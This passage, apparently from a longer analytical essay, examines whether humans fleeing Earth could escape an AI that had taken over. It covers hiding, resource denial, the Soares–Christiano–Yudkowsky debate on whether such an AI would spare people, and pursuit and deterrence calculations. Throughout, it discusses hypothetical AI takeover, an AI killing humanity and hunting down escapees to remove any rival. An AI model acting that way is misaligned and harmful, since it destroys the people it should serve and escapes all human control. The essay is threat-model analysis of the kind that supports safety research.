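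All of this assumes the most widely accepted model of the universe, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the universe's expansion doesn't keep accelerating, a pursuer may eventually be able to reach any place.

### Hiding

Escapees who can't outrun the AI might keep it from learning where they went. Sandberg suggests that a weaker group may do best by launching early and in secret. Armstrong and Sandberg also think a group could get away if its pursuers learned its direction too late, though they find this more plausible for a civilization that already occupies several star systems. If everyone starts from Earth, the AI could search the launch site's records and question the people who built the ship.

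Another option is to launch many ships in different directions at once. If each ship independently had a 1 percent chance of escaping the AI, 300 ships would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. But the chances probably aren't independent, as with the factory owner's many triggers.

Settlers fleeing into space would find it much harder to hide from an AI that plans to visit every star than from people with telescopes. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that an alien civilization could easily stay hidden from us, for example by putting small solar collectors on planets in a dozen star systems. But they estimate that self-copying probes could reach nearly every reachable star in two or three rounds of copying. The AI would then find the settlers when it came to use their star, even if it had never looked for them. They also describe "police probes", which a dominant group might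 send everywhere just to stop anyone from escaping, though an expansionist AI would be sending probes everywhere anyway.

The best hiding place would therefore be somewhere with nothing the AI wanted, such as the empty space between galaxies. Like Scott's hill farmers, people there would be safer because they were poor, but they would be much poorer than the farmers. With no sunlight or new materials, they would have to live on what they had brought.

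Escapees could also try to strip the places they passed through of resources. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who stop at one place, launch new ships from there and repeat the process. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that such a frontier would use up resources as it moved, denying them to any pursuers. Like scorched earth in earlier wars, this can't stop a pursuer that brings its own supplies, and the probes in *Eternity in six hours* fly straight to their destinations without refueling.

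### Would an AI bother to chase them?

Pursuit would use very little energy. If launching all the fusion probes takes six hours of the swarm's energy output, launching one takes about 14 microseconds' worth. Distance therefore won't protect escapees the way mountains protected the Maroons. Whether the AI follows them depends on what it would gain by catching them and on any danger or benefit it sees in leaving them alone.

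Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in people would kill everyone on Earth. It could use the energy in living things, and even if it left them alone, the planet would freeze once the AI had surrounded the Sun with collectors. He rejects the suggestion that it would mine asteroids instead, because it could do both. He also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it.

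The first of these reasons is much weaker for people who have left, since they no longer need the Earth or its sunlight and at most occupy another star that the AI might want. The second is stronger. In a comment on Soares's post, one critic argues that several superintelligent police could guard each person on Earth using little energy compared with what the person uses. But people who had gone to unknown places many light-years away would be harder to guard, and they could be building a rival AI there. So flight could raise $S$, the security the AI gains by getting rid of people, and an AI that would tolerate people under guard might still hunt them down if they fled.

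But Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, argues in a reply to Soares that sparing people would use up only a minute share of what is available in space. He guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. People routinely spend more than a trillionth of their resources on preserving nature, respecting gods they don't believe in and many other things they care about only a little. Even a slight preference about whether people lived would matter more to an AI than the resources.

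Yudkowsky doesn't think a superintelligence would spare the Earth just because doing so would use very little of its resources. He points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's \$170 billion is \$77, and Arnault won't send you \$77 just because you ask. Yudkowsky's point is that even someone very rich needs a reason to give away a trivial amount. Christiano's suggested reason is that the AI might care about people slightly. He and Soares disagree about how likely that is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Christiano thinks there are many ways AIs could come to care a little about the civilization that made them, and that nobody understands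 their psychology well enough to rule this out.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates an 85 percent chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80 percent chance that a small motive would be enough, for a combined chance of about 70 percent. The motive might be concern for people, or trade with aliens or other powerful agents that would reward the AI for sparing them. A small motive might not be enough if the AI was very impatient, or if several AIs were racing one another and none could risk slowing down. Christiano thinks a conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. In such a conflict, escapees might find one AI willing to shelter them from another, but that AI would also urgently need resources.

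The post's author later raised their estimate of the chance that an AI's industrial growth would kill most people from about 25 percent to about 35 percent. These are one person's guesses, and they concern people in general, not people who have fled.

### A billionth of the universe is still a lot

In a comment on the same post, a critic objects that a tiny fraction of the reachable universe can still be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. An AI that liked people a little might like what it could do with a galaxy much more. The critic compares this to a shopper who values a peach at \$5 and an apple at five cents, and who therefore spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1 percent for apples.

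By Ord's figures, an AI that delayed its expansion by a month to spare the Earth would lose about a quarter of a galaxy on average, and a year's delay would lose it about three. An AI that values every galaxy equally would wait a year only if sparing people were worth more to it than those three galaxies, even though there are billions of others.

The critic accepts that the argument for sparing people could work if each extra galaxy was worth less to the AI than the one before. Suppose sparing people would use up a billionth of the reachable universe, or 20 galaxies. If every doubling of its resources is worth the same to the AI, losing those 20 galaxies is as bad as losing 1.4 billionths of a doubling. The AI would then need to care about people only very slightly, no matter how large the universe was.

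The post's author replies that diminishing returns aren't strictly necessary. An AI might give people a fixed share of its resources however rich it became, or it might respect the wishes of beings that already exist. For example, even people trying to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The critic doubts that AIs trained by reinforcement learning would have values like these. Nobody yet knows who is right, and the answer may depend on how the AI was trained.

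Another commenter in the same discussion suggests that buyers might want stored copies of human minds rather than living people. The commenter argues that the AI could keep such copies using fewer resources and sell them to a wider range of customers. An AI with these copies would have less reason to tolerate a settlement of living people who might threaten it.

Tiny amounts can also count against escapees. If an AI that valued every galaxy equally thought there was one chance in a billion that the escapees would someday take everything from it, its expected loss from leaving them alone would be 20 galaxies. Sending a probe after them would use 14 microseconds' worth of energy. Christiano thinks an advanced AI could easily reduce the danger from people to less than one in a billion, but he was considering the resources it would need to protect itself, and killing escapees might be one of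 the ways that takes relatively few.

### Could settlers ruin a star system before losing it?

If escapees can't rely on the AI's indifference or kindness, they might try to deter it from invading their new home. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably invade resources that an advanced civilization has already claimed. If the defenders could turn matter into energy, they could waste everything before the invader got it, and the invader would have used up resources on the journey for nothing. He makes an exception for an invader that wants something besides resources.

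The settlers' threat is the same as the factory owner's. If they pose no danger and are certain to destroy the prize, even a small loss from attacking is enough to deter the AI. But an AI that fears they will build a rival has the kind of motive that Sandberg excludes. It would get what it wanted if the settlers ruined their own system and died there.

Sandberg also has in mind civilizations at the limits of technology, while escapees might have arrived only a few years before their pursuer. Nobody has shown that such settlers could ruin a star system, so any estimate is conjecture. Suppose they need $\tau$ years after arriving to prepare the destruction. Then they can threaten only systems that they reach at least $\tau$ years before the AI, which means those within a distance of

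$$\frac{uv(T-\tau)}{v-u}$$

This is the pursuit formula with the preparation time subtracted from the head start. If preparation took 31 years, as the solar swarm would, a ten-year head start would be useless. With a 40-year head start, settlers traveling at 50% of light speed could threaten systems up to 9 light-years away if the pursuer traveled at 99%. If the settlers traveled at 99% and the pursuer at 99.9%, that range would be about 990 light-years.

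It's also unclear what ruining a system would involve. Pulling a planet like Mercury apart takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes, so settlers with a finished swarm might manage it within days. But the AI could still collect most of the rubble, and the star would keep shining, so most of the system's value would survive, as most of Kuwait's oil did. The settlers could probably only delay the AI's use of the system, unless they could turn a star's matter into energy, which nobody knows how to do on anything like that scale.

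Destroying every star within 990 light-years of the Sun would matter little to an AI that could expand across the universe. That region holds perhaps 20 million stars, and Ord puts the number in the reachable universe at $10^{21}$ or more, so the AI would lose at most one part in 50 trillion. It would do better to attack if it thought the settlers had a greater chance than that of someday taking everything from it.

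People who stayed behind could threaten the AI with a larger loss than those who fled. If they could set it back ten years by wrecking its first mines and power stations, it would lose about 30 galaxies, tens of thousands of times as much as the escapees could destroy. Escapees gain leverage only if they can destroy or deny resources faster than the AI can secure them. They are most likely to manage that close to home, before the AI has spread, but leaving takes them away from the targets that matter most to it.

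The settlers would also have trouble making the threat. A message from a settlement 100 light-years away takes a century to reach the AI, and by then its probes may already be on their way. They could instead announce the threat when they left Earth, but the AI would then know that someone had escaped and have a reason to look for them.
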